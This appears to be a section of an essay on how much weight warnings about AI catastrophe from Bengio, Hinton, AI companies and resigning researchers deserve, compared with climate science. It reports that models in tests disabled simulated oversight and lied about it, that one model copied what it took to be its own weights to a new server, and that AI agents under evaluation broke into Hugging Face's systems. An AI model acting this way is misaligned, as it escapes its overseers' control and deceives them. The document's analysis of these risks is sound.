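Bengio has been most influential as chair of the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments requested at the Bletchley summit. The British government's AI institute and Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio advises, supply the report's secretariat.

More than 30 writers produced the second edition, published in February 2026. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft for review to senior advisers, representatives of companies and civil society, and an advisory panel with one nominee each from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the civil-society reviewers included the Royal Society. The United States had backed the first edition but declined to back this one.

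The writers decided which comments to accept, and Bengio had final responsibility. The national nominees gave only technical feedback, so their names on the panel do not mean that 29 governments agreed with the contents. The founders of deep learning lent the report their standing, but the people who worked on it included well-known sceptics as well as worried scientists. Hinton and Russell were senior advisers, and so was Narayanan, whose co-author on "AI as Normal Technology", Sayash Kapoor, was one of the writers.

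In the chapter on loss of control, Bengio and colleagues define the term as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. They report that some experts take seriously "the marginalisation or extinction of humanity", while others find such outcomes implausible. They write that, for loss of control to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use it harmfully, and a setting that allows this.

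They found early signs of the abilities, mostly in laboratories. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied what it took to be its own weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, to a new server. But the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and they could not yet work on their own for long. A simpler experiment showed how the wrong goal can arise. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

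That last finding was bound to become outdated. The writers used evidence from before December 2025, and they noted that the length of task an agent can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, agents could handle tasks about two and a half times as long by late September 2026.

### The United Nations and the laureates of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach became the subject of the first special brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly had set up in 2025, with Bengio as co-chair. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio as saying that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that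 allows it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

The panel also changed the definition of "loss of control". Its brief defines it as the point at which people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. An incident that people end can meet this definition, but it falls well short of the one in February's report, which requires that regaining control be nearly or completely impossible. Because both documents use the same term, a reader could mistake the Hugging Face breach for the catastrophe described in the earlier report. The panel did not confuse the two, and it called neglect of basic cybersecurity the default interpretation. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI would remain controllable.

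Bengio speaks more strongly for himself than for the committees he leads. In *AI Is at a Turning Point*, Bengio (2026) described recent incidents as a preview of losing control. Two days after the panel published its brief, he told the UN Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent" (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). The *International AI Safety Report* states that it does not necessarily represent its chair's views, but listeners may still give his personal warnings the authority of those committees. Bengio had a role in the report, the brief, the article and the speech, so they are not four fully independent sources.

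The wider work of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI focuses less on catastrophe. Its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep up with AI's capabilities.

Nobel laureates joined two collective statements that same month, mainly about AI's economic effects and nuclear weapons rather than a machine escaping control. On 13 July, more than 200 economists and technology leaders asked for action on job losses and other economic effects of AI, The Express Tribune's *Nobel laureates among more than 200 experts urging action* (2026) reported. *Nobel Prize winners, former Google CEO sound alarm on AI* (Sunil, 2026) counts sixteen laureates among them. Three days later, laureates, scientists and religious leaders who had met in Rome signed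 a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (Dumont, 2026) identifies the organiser as an assembly of laureates devoted to those two dangers.

The Rome declaration came closer to addressing catastrophic risk. It warned that combining AI with nuclear weapons was eroding human control over decisions on which humanity's survival depends (Diaz-Maurin, 2026, *AI for peace*), and it called on people to "disarm the next arms race" (Adibuah, 2026, *Experts, scholars sign Rome declaration for AI, nuclear disarmament*). That danger could come from generals trusting a fast but unreliable system, even if no AI system pursued goals of its own. "Nobel laureates warn about AI" was an accurate summary of both statements, but neither adds much support to Hinton's argument. The Royal Society Fellows who wrote to their president that September addressed existential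 risk directly, though they wrote as individuals and not for the academy.

### From "safety" to "security"

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Its American counterpart dropped "safety" from its name a few months later.

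The British institute's later work suggests that the government continued to study catastrophic risk after the name change. In 2025 the institute tested how well AI models could carry out the steps needed to copy themselves onto other computers, an ability that matters mainly for loss of control. It did give up the broad sense of "safety", which had also covered social harms. The new name appeals to people who care about national defence, but it fits the deliberate actions of criminals and hostile states better than it fits a machine with the wrong goal.

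### The argument from expert testimony

People who cite Hinton and Bengio usually rely on an argument that they leave unstated:

1. Hinton and Bengio understand AI systems better than almost anyone.
2. That understanding helps them to predict whether AI will cause a catastrophe.
3. They have no interest that would explain their warnings.
4. No experts of similar standing disagree.
5. So other people should believe the warnings.

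The founders' understanding of AI is real but incomplete, because neural networks learn from data and even their developers cannot fully explain what happens inside them. Hinton's old forecast of 30 to 50 years shows that a founder can badly misjudge how fast the field will move. His defenders can reply that he revised the forecast when the evidence changed, and that the sceptics on the AAAI and Stanford panels did no better. Knowing how networks learn is also enough to recognise that copies of a network can pool their knowledge.

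It is less clear that this technical knowledge helps anyone predict harm. Whether people lose control of AI depends partly on where companies and armies decide to use it, and on how much they skimp on safeguards to keep up with rivals. Hinton has no special insight into such decisions. Krueger shares the founders' alarm, yet he told Mattila that the source of the problem was more likely to be social than technical. Still, nobody can predict what a system will do in the world without knowing what it is able to do, so technical knowledge is necessary but not sufficient. This is a good reason to prefer a mixed committee to a single famous scientist.

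The claim that they have nothing to gain was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Bengio has since founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build trustworthy AI. *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that it has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, so he would find it awkward to announce that the danger had passed. The money cannot explain why he changed his mind, because it came afterwards, but it may make him less likely to change it again. Both men also face a subtler temptation, because an inventor who says that his invention could end the world is also saying that it is tremendously important. At the Security Council, Bengio answered a similar suspicion, that company warnings are a marketing stunt, by pointing out that many independent experts had validated the behaviour in question. This was the right kind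 of answer because it does not depend on anybody's motives.

Experts of similar standing disagree about catastrophic risk from AI. Bojić (2025), in *Risk and responsibility at the frontier of AI*, analysed two long interviews with each of the three Turing laureates. Hinton's interviews contained 28 passages on existential and other long-term risks, and he repeatedly put the chance of human extinction at 10 to 20 percent. LeCun's contained five, and he endorsed no risk of extinction in any of them. The counts are rough because Bojić chose interviews that touched on risk and sorted the passages alone, but the disagreement is obvious without them. For a reader who trusts the three men equally, LeCun's dissent offsets one of the other two endorsements.

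A weaker version of the argument survives these objections. At least two people who know the technology very well, and who had more to lose than to gain when they first spoke out, think a catastrophe is possible, and their peers have not shown that they are wrong. This is enough to justify studying the question, even if a reader does not accept Hinton's 10 to 20 percent, but it does not establish that a catastrophe is likely.

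### Whether the warnings changed opinion or policy

The ideal test would show randomly chosen people the same warning with and without Hinton's name, as Huber and colleagues did with the finance paper. Comparable evidence on AI risk is scarce, and the events of 2023 are a poor substitute for it.

Many people were already worried about AI when the extinction statement was released. The press release cited a recent poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future. The poll came before the statement, so the statement cannot have caused this result, although Hinton's interview and the March letter may have contributed to public worry.

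The timing weakens claims about the statement's effect on policy just as much. Governments held their first AI safety summit five months after the statement, but policy discussions had begun before it. Roose reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had met President Biden and Vice President Harris earlier in May to discuss regulation. The statement could still have strengthened the position of officials who wanted to act.

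Krueger had hoped governments would react more strongly. He joined the founding team of Britain's institute and left early in 2024, partly because he thought its safety tests gave false assurance and partly because he could not keep warning the public while working there.

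## The authority of AI companies

Bengio, a Turing Award winner, addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies build the systems under discussion, spoke there too. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter to AI researchers, describes their speeches as very similar to Bengio's own.

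An AI company's prestige comes from models that anyone can try and from the computing power and salaries that attract people to build them, whereas a professor's comes mostly from other professors, who decide whose work to cite and whom to hire. The company's researchers also see new models before outsiders do, so even a famous professor may have to rely on their account of what those models can do, although the company profits from the technology it warns about.

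### How companies made safety research a career

In the early 2010s, DeepMind offered people who wanted to build very intelligent machines for humanity's benefit more resources, research time and prestige than a university did, according to Transformer. From its founding, OpenAI employed many researchers to work on preventing an AI catastrophe, Fortune (2024) reported. Some of its safety staff later left to start Anthropic. Doctoral students who worried about extinction might be mocked for it, but that concern could now help them get well-paid jobs.

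The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, though this compares trainees with qualified employees. The gap in computing power is harder to close. Less than ten years ago, researchers could train a language model on a handful of specialised chips. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 chips and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers therefore feel they have to work in industry. Yet some company employees report having little more access to the best models than academics have, so part of industry's attraction is the belief that it offers better access.

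The companies' standing also affects what other people study. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thinks interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal parts, grew because of "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Naomi Saphra and a co-author wrote in 2024 that demand from students and funders had pushed some academics into the same topic. Morgan and colleagues found that topics often spread when graduates of prestigious universities took jobs elsewhere, but Anthropic seems to have influenced departments without placing anyone in them.

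A company can withdraw its support quickly. In mid-2023 OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to a new team called Superalignment, led by Jan Leike and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Lawfare called this "not a trivial commitment", since computing power is the company's main expense. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost at once. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker report, the team had received only 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power. Altman told the magazine that his "vibes" did not match much of traditional AI safety, but that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

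In August 2026 OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The work may well have continued, but a separate team with a name and a leader gives a subject standing inside a company, and that standing lasts only as long as the executives want it to. By comparison, Oxford's philosophers took about four years to close Bostrom's institute after freezing it.

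### Publication without peer review

Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he had felt "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure. But from around 2022, DeepMind and OpenAI restricted what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee, who asked to stay anonymous, remembered an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most comments from outside the research team concerned how a text would look, not whether it was right. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start, so some of the missing research was probably never drafted.

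Journal reviewers also reject papers for bad reasons, but they don't usually lose money if the paper is right. Industry also influences universities. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, interviewed the editors of a journal issue on AI and power, who believe that "the power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" limit what computer scientists can publish. One editor, Jacob Metcalf, recalled that earlier reviewers had in effect told contributors not to mention power. The editors had sought out papers that were struggling to find a publisher, so their collection can't show how common this is.

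Safety researchers at companies and non-profits often skip peer review because it is slow. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, compares three months in frontier AI to three years anywhere else. Reviewing in computer science is also often poor. The work is hard and unpaid, and some academics now have ChatGPT do it. Skipping peer review may therefore mean losing less scrutiny than an outsider would expect.

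They may lose more in public trust. Transformer cites a Pew survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's interest, and argues that peer review and years of training help earn that trust. The survey covers scientists in general and does not show where the trust comes from. Still, a reader who knows nothing about AI can ask whether independent experts have checked a paper, and they have not checked much of the safety research.

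In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for such checks in ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break the system that bore on its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations seriously. If a quarter of all alignment papers cited such a check, a random sample of ten would include no such paper only about 6 percent of the time (0.75¹⁰), so the practice is probably uncommon. But Navaie classified the papers alone, and a new paper cannot cite a replication if nobody has had time to attempt one.

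Some non-profits now test the companies' models, but they have close ties to those companies. METR is one of the best known, and its founder and several of its researchers came from frontier labs. Transformer's sources thought that people generally handled such ties in good faith, but an outsider can't easily confirm that.

### Three readings of a company's warning

When the head of an AI company says that AI could kill everyone, he may believe it. He may also be advertising, since the warning implies that his company's product is powerful, or trying to influence government regulation.

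| Reading | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Sincere testimony | Leaders say the same in private, admit embarrassing facts, and give up time or money because of the danger |
| Advertising | Leaders sound more alarmed in public than in private, say little about their own failures, and give up little |
| A bid to shape regulation | Leaders ask for rules that hurt rivals more than themselves, and resist rules that would stop their own work |

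Transformer argues that the warnings are advertising by contrasting AI companies with tobacco companies, which denied that their product was dangerous. AI companies announce the danger, then say that responsible companies like theirs must build the technology before someone less responsible does. In Hendrix's interview, the researcher Shazeda Ahmed argued for the third reading, saying that technology companies play on American fears of losing to China so that the government listens to them about regulation instead of to a wider range of experts. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, similarly argues that terms such as "catastrophic risk" mainly serve particular commercial and political interests. These arguments do not show that the companies' leaders are insincere, because people can profit from saying what they believe.

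Some of the best evidence that AI founders sincerely feared catastrophe comes from a critic, Émile Torres, whose reporting prompted Bostrom to publish his old email. Torres told Hendrix that profit explains half or less of why the leading AI companies exist. According to Torres, DeepMind's founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg already moved in futurist circles, where people thought that superintelligent machines would bring either utopia or destruction. If so, they took the danger seriously before they had anything to sell, though this doesn't establish why their company, or any other, repeats the warning now.

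What leaders say in private also counts against the view that the companies' warnings are advertising. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives choose calmer words for the press than they use among colleagues (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)). Executives who used fear as advertising would sound more alarmed in public than in private. Altman blamed some of the public's unease on the industry's failure to explain AI's benefits, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026), which suggests that he regarded fear as bad for business. A former OpenAI researcher also told Transformer that there was "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's promise than about its downsides. A company that used fear as advertising would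 have set a lower bar for warnings, at least vague ones, though it would still have a reason to hide particular failures.

AI companies have a mixed record of making sacrifices for safety. Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed the release of a model over safety concerns. After their models broke out of test environments that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated. But on 28 August OpenAI also began training a model that it called significantly more powerful than its best public one, according to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). The pauses were a sacrifice, but they followed incidents that could have led to lawsuits, and a company that cared only about its reputation might have done the same.

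Amodei has called for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced systems before release. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has favoured binding rules that might slow every company. The Trump administration was resisting such rules, so a company that wanted light regulation only had to keep quiet. But large companies could still benefit if expensive tests kept out smaller competitors. Company records of how executives discussed these proposals would be much better evidence of their motives, as would a company's support for a rule that stopped its own next model without restricting its rivals.

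OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing to sell shares to the public, which legally requires them to describe their risks to investors. Anthropic's prospectus acknowledges existential risks, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*. This acknowledgment is weaker evidence than it looks, because lawyers put almost any risk in a prospectus. Investors can sue over a risk the company left out, but hardly ever over one it listed.

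Sincerity is the best supported of the three readings, though it explains the warning better than the remedy. An executive can sincerely believe that AI may kill everyone and then persuade himself, with less evidence, that the safest course is for his own company to build it first. The conflict of interest mostly distorts this second belief. Bengio rejects that belief outright in his letter because he thinks no company or country is ready to build such systems safely.

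### Coxon, Hubinger and Robinson

Coxon was 27 and had worked on pretraining, the first stage of training a model, for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure of the race, but did not call it fake. In that race, researchers carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

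The whistleblower left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He still owned a stake in OpenAI, so he would lose money again if his warning lowered that company's value. This makes a selfish motive unlikely. But he had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he said he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. His charge against Anthropic was largely a prediction about what competition would make it do.

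Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, estimated the chance of extinction at more than 10 percent in a reply supporting Coxon. He added that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. This admission is much better evidence than the estimate, which newspapers preferred. Nobody, including the head of an alignment team, has a tested method for estimating the chance of extinction. But Hubinger is as well placed as anyone to know whether Anthropic has a plan, and he made the admission while the company was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion.

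His colleague Samuel Marks, who also spoke only for himself, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, the fear is not confined to junior staff who misunderstand the technology, and senior staff have more to explain. The computer scientist Cal Newport found the replies more shocking than the resignation, and titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport). A reader who believes Hubinger completely may therefore trust Anthropic less.

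The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that neither company commented immediately. According to a Ukrainian news report by Sizov (2026), Amodei published a plan for developing AI more cautiously within days. Executives at both companies had already argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, since more powerful models usually seem to follow users' intentions better, though they accepted that those models' failures can be more serious.

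Coxon reached far more people than his seniors had. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the audiences for three resignation statements on X. Leike's had 6.1 million views in May 2024. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, had about 1 million when he left Anthropic in February 2026. Coxon's had more than 100 million within days. Leike had the most personal prestige of the three, so prestige alone does not explain the difference. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's timing helped, because opposition to data centres had by then made the public hostile to AI companies. He also warns that people may believe a claim because they encounter it repeatedly, so a large audience is no evidence that the speaker is correct. Prestige still played some part, since Hubinger's reply gave Coxon the backing of a senior scientist who still worked at the company.

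David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he wrote that the company's culture was broken. OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He argued that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as the models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices.

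Robinson's argument concerns procedures he saw at first hand, and an outside inspector with access could check most of it. It doesn't depend on an estimate of when machines will surpass people. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over an alleged leak, but nobody has reported a connection between the dismissals and Robinson's resignation.

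### Bengio's call and the November lawsuit

Five days after Robinson's essay, Bengio asked safety-minded staff to leave the frontier labs. He admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and he suspected that some of his readers were doing the same. He granted that staff had real reasons to stay, above all the information and resources that only insiders have. But he thought safety work at the companies was not slowing the race enough and sometimes had to give way to making the next model easier to ship.

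If safety researchers lend a company respectability, their departure would take some of it away, but it would also leave decisions about dangerous models to people who worry less. Bengio's letter does not show which effect is larger, and he has an interest in the answer, because he told readers that LawZero and similar groups lacked "time, and people like you". He also drew on his own prestige by addressing the letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work".

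On 12 November 2026, four non-profits filed suit in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They asked a judge to use California's unfair competition law to freeze development of the most advanced models (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). The complaint quotes warnings by the companies' own executives. The plaintiffs argue that no other industry may treat "its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). No defendant had filed a response by the following day, and no court had ruled on the claims.

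The warnings are good evidence of what the executives believed, but weaker evidence that they were right. The complaint offers stronger evidence where it cites documented cyberattacks by AI systems, which do not depend on anybody's opinion. The suit could make future company warnings more believable, because an executive who keeps talking about extinction after plaintiffs have quoted him in court has more to lose. Warnings could also become less frequent, since the executive's lawyers have a new reason to tell him to stop, and at OpenAI the staff who could enforce such advice were already reviewing publications.

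### Whether leaving makes a person more credible

Resigning removes one obvious reason for doubt, since a former employee no longer has a salary to protect. How much doubt it removes depends on what the person gave up. Axios noted that other researchers had resigned over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares already secure, whereas Coxon gave his up. Miles Brundage, a policy adviser, left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought he could be "more effective externally", according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. An outsider can learn little about the danger from that reason, sensible as it is.

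Leaving a company does not make anyone better at forecasting extinction, and some of what former employees know goes out of date. If Hobbhahn is right about the pace of the field, somebody who left in early 2024 knew little more about the models of late 2026 than an attentive outsider did. Knowledge of how a company makes decisions lasts longer, which is another reason to take Robinson seriously.

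Resignations also don't show how many researchers fear a catastrophe. If ten researchers out of a thousand resign with a warning, nearly all of the remaining 990 might agree with them, or hardly any. People who leave out of fear are probably more worried than the colleagues who stay, and some people leave for other reasons. The same week that Sharma left Anthropic, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI because it was putting advertisements in ChatGPT, and Tech Brew (2026) described both as part of one wave of "loud quitting".

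The people who stayed have partly answered that question. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs, by Nolan's count, signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, still depended on the companies whose work they wanted to be able to slow. Two months later, when Coxon said that his former colleagues were privately afraid, Hubinger and Marks could confirm it because they still worked at his former company. If such people follow Bengio's advice, there may be nobody inside to confirm what the next researcher to resign says.

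## Comparison with climate science, nanotechnology and geoengineering

The history of AI alone is not enough to separate the effect of prestige from that of progress. Comparisons with climate science, nanotechnology and geoengineering (the deliberate, large-scale alteration of the climate) help somewhat, because famous scientists backed or attacked those subjects in different circumstances. In each case, it matters how good the evidence was when eminent people took sides, which body they spoke for, how that body handled disagreement, who opposed them and what became of the original framing.

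### The Charney report

In 1979 the Carter administration wanted to make liquid fuel from coal, and several scientists warned that this would add carbon dioxide to the air. The White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences how far it could trust existing research on warming. Nine scientists, led by the MIT meteorologist Jule Charney, met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. The National Research Council published their findings as *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979).

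The group concentrated on how much the planet would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled, and did not try to predict how much fuel people would burn or how societies would cope. The more realistic computer models gave 2 to 3.5°C. Its nine members looked for anything the models had missed that could cancel the warming, such as extra cloud, and found nothing strong enough. They settled on about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. They also thought the oceans might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by decades, so people might notice nothing until a considerable change was inevitable.

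Scientists had measured a rise in carbon dioxide from about 314 parts per million in 1958 to 334 in 1979, but nobody had yet shown that it was warming the planet. Charney's group was therefore making a forecast, as people who warn about AI do. Forty years later, Nicholls (2019) pointed out in *The Charney Report* that the forecast had held up well. In 2021 the UN's climate panel still gave 3°C as its best estimate of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

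The report carried more of the academy's prestige than some of the academy's members wanted. That October, the Climate Research Board, which had overseen the study, complained that people were treating it as the board's formal position. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) quotes the board's objection to the study's "hurried and irregular procedures". The board's own chairman had encouraged the misunderstanding by writing in the foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late", although the nine scientists had recommended no policy.

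Charney's group explained its reasoning model by model in a 34-page report, so critics could check it for mistakes. Thirty years later, the AAAI panel gave its critics no comparable explanation.

### Hansen's testimony

On 23 June 1988 James Hansen, who directed a NASA climate institute in New York, told a Senate committee that the warming had begun, and by then he had measurements to support the claim. *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change* (Hansen, 1988) states that the planet was about 0.4°C warmer than its 1950 to 1980 average, and that there was only about a 1 percent chance of so large a warming by accident. Hansen concluded "with 99 percent confidence" that the warming trend was real. His 1 percent was the chance of seeing that much warming if only natural variation were at work, which is not quite the same as the chance that the trend was unreal.

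Hansen argued separately that greenhouse gases were the cause. The warming was about as large as his models predicted, and some of its features also matched. For example, the upper atmosphere was cooling while the ground warmed, which a brighter sun would not explain. He had "a high degree of confidence" in this cause but gave no probability, and he told the senators that the finer signs were only beginning to emerge.

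Journalists merged the two claims. Press Herald (1988) reported that Hansen saw only a 1 percent chance that he was wrong to blame greenhouse gases. Hansen had told the committee that "we cannot blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect", but twenty years later Columbia Magazine's *Hansen to Congress* reported that he had been 99 percent certain that pollution was already causing droughts and heat waves.

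The magazine also reports that within weeks several members of Congress sponsored bills to regulate carbon dioxide. Hansen's position at NASA helped him get a hearing, as did that summer's heat and drought. But his 99 percent figure came from public temperature records, unlike an AI researcher's personal estimate of the chance of extinction, and anyone who distrusted him could repeat the calculation.

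### How the climate panel handles disagreement

The same year, two UN bodies created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the research for governments. The rules in IPCC (2013) set out the main stages of a report:

1. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts. The panel's scientific leaders choose authors from these lists and elsewhere, and aim for a range of views and regions.
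2. The authors draft chapters from published research. They have to identify any opposing view that has significant scientific or technical support, and give the arguments for it.
3. Outside experts review the first draft, and governments and experts review the second.
4. Government delegates discuss the summary for policymakers line by line with the authors until everyone agrees. They accept the longer chapters as a whole.

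Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who cannot be among its authors. The editors must make sure an annex describes any important scientific differences that remain, according to IPCC (2024). The panel later publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies.

*Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas* counts 782 authors, 66,000 peer-reviewed articles and almost 200,000 review comments across the IPCC's assessment reports. The *International AI Safety Report*, which copies parts of the IPCC's method, has just over 30 writers. Most readers could not name a single IPCC author, so the panel's prestige must come largely from its procedure, while the AI report still depends a good deal on the fame of its chair.

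Governments can also influence the framing. A carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. When delegates met in 2013 to approve a summary that used the idea, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were among those that opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, according to *Changing climate change*. The chapter's writers had heard rumours of trouble and had prepared support for each sentence. The carbon budget stayed in the summary, but it was reportedly the last part to be approved.

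Mach, Freeman and colleagues found that government approval generally lengthens these summaries by at least 17 percent. The added length may make them harder for a busy minister to use, though it doesn't necessarily make them weaker.

The procedure also misses some mistakes. In 2007, the year the panel shared the Nobel Peace Prize, its report wrongly predicted that the Himalayas would lose all their glaciers within about 25 years. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* describes how this error, together with a scandal over climate scientists' leaked emails, led the panel to change its procedures.

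### Counting the papers

By the early 2000s American politicians often said that climate scientists disagreed about whether people were causing global warming. The historian Naomi Oreskes tested this in 2004 by reading the abstracts of 928 papers published from 1993 to 2003. She judged that three quarters of them accepted, explicitly or implicitly, that people were the cause. The rest took no position, and none rejected it. *Science* first reported that she had found the papers by searching for "climate change". *Corrections and Clarifications* (2005) gives the narrower term she had used, "global climate change".

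*Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (Cook et al., 2013) extended the count to 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. Volunteers rated them without seeing who had written them, so an author's reputation could not affect the result.

| Position on human-caused warming | Abstracts | Share of all abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | 3,896 | 32.6% |
| No position | 7,930 | 66.4% |
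| Rejected | 78 | 0.7% |
| Uncertain | 40 | 0.3% |

The 97 percent figure leaves out abstracts that took no position on the cause of global warming. Among the other 4,014, 3,896 (97.1 percent) endorsed a human cause. The volunteers who rated the abstracts came from a website that defends the consensus, and pairs of them at first disagreed on about a third of the endorsement ratings. The team also asked scientists to rate their own papers, which gave 97.2 percent, although only 14 percent of those invited replied. The economist Richard Tol severely criticised the study's methods but did not doubt that the consensus existed.

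The share of papers that endorse a human cause for global warming depends heavily on the rules for counting. Using Oreskes's period and search term, Cook's volunteers found endorsement in only 28 percent of abstracts. Oreskes had found it in 75 percent because she assumed that papers about the effects of warming, or ways to limit it, accepted that humans were the cause. Neither she nor the volunteers found any rejections. In 2021 Mark Lynas and colleagues drew a random sample of 3,000 from more than 88,000 newer papers and found four that were sceptical.

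Public recognition of global warming came much later than scientific support. Oreskes, in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, recalls that National Geographic declared 2004 the year in which global warming "got respect". That was 25 years after the Charney report and nine years after the IPCC had found strong evidence of human influence. If institutional prestige speeds acceptance, it did so slowly in this case.

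Surveys of AI researchers show no comparable consensus about extinction. Counting abstracts would not help much in measuring agreement, since the question is irrelevant to the topics of most machine learning papers.

### Eminent physicists on the other side

Oreskes and Erik Conway argue in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010) that prestige also delayed action on climate change. The book focuses on three American physicists. Frederick Seitz had been president of the National Academy of Sciences. William Nierenberg had directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography and sat on the board that oversaw the Charney study. Robert Jastrow had founded the NASA institute that Hansen later ran.

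In 1984 the three founded the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that first defended President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Five years later it published a report that blamed the sun for much of the warming. Oreskes and Conway think the founders opposed environmental regulation on political grounds and that officials and journalists listened to them because of their standing in Cold War physics. In 1998 Seitz signed a letter supporting a petition against the Kyoto climate treaty. The organisers mailed it with an article formatted to look like one from the academy's journal, and the academy publicly distanced itself from the petition.

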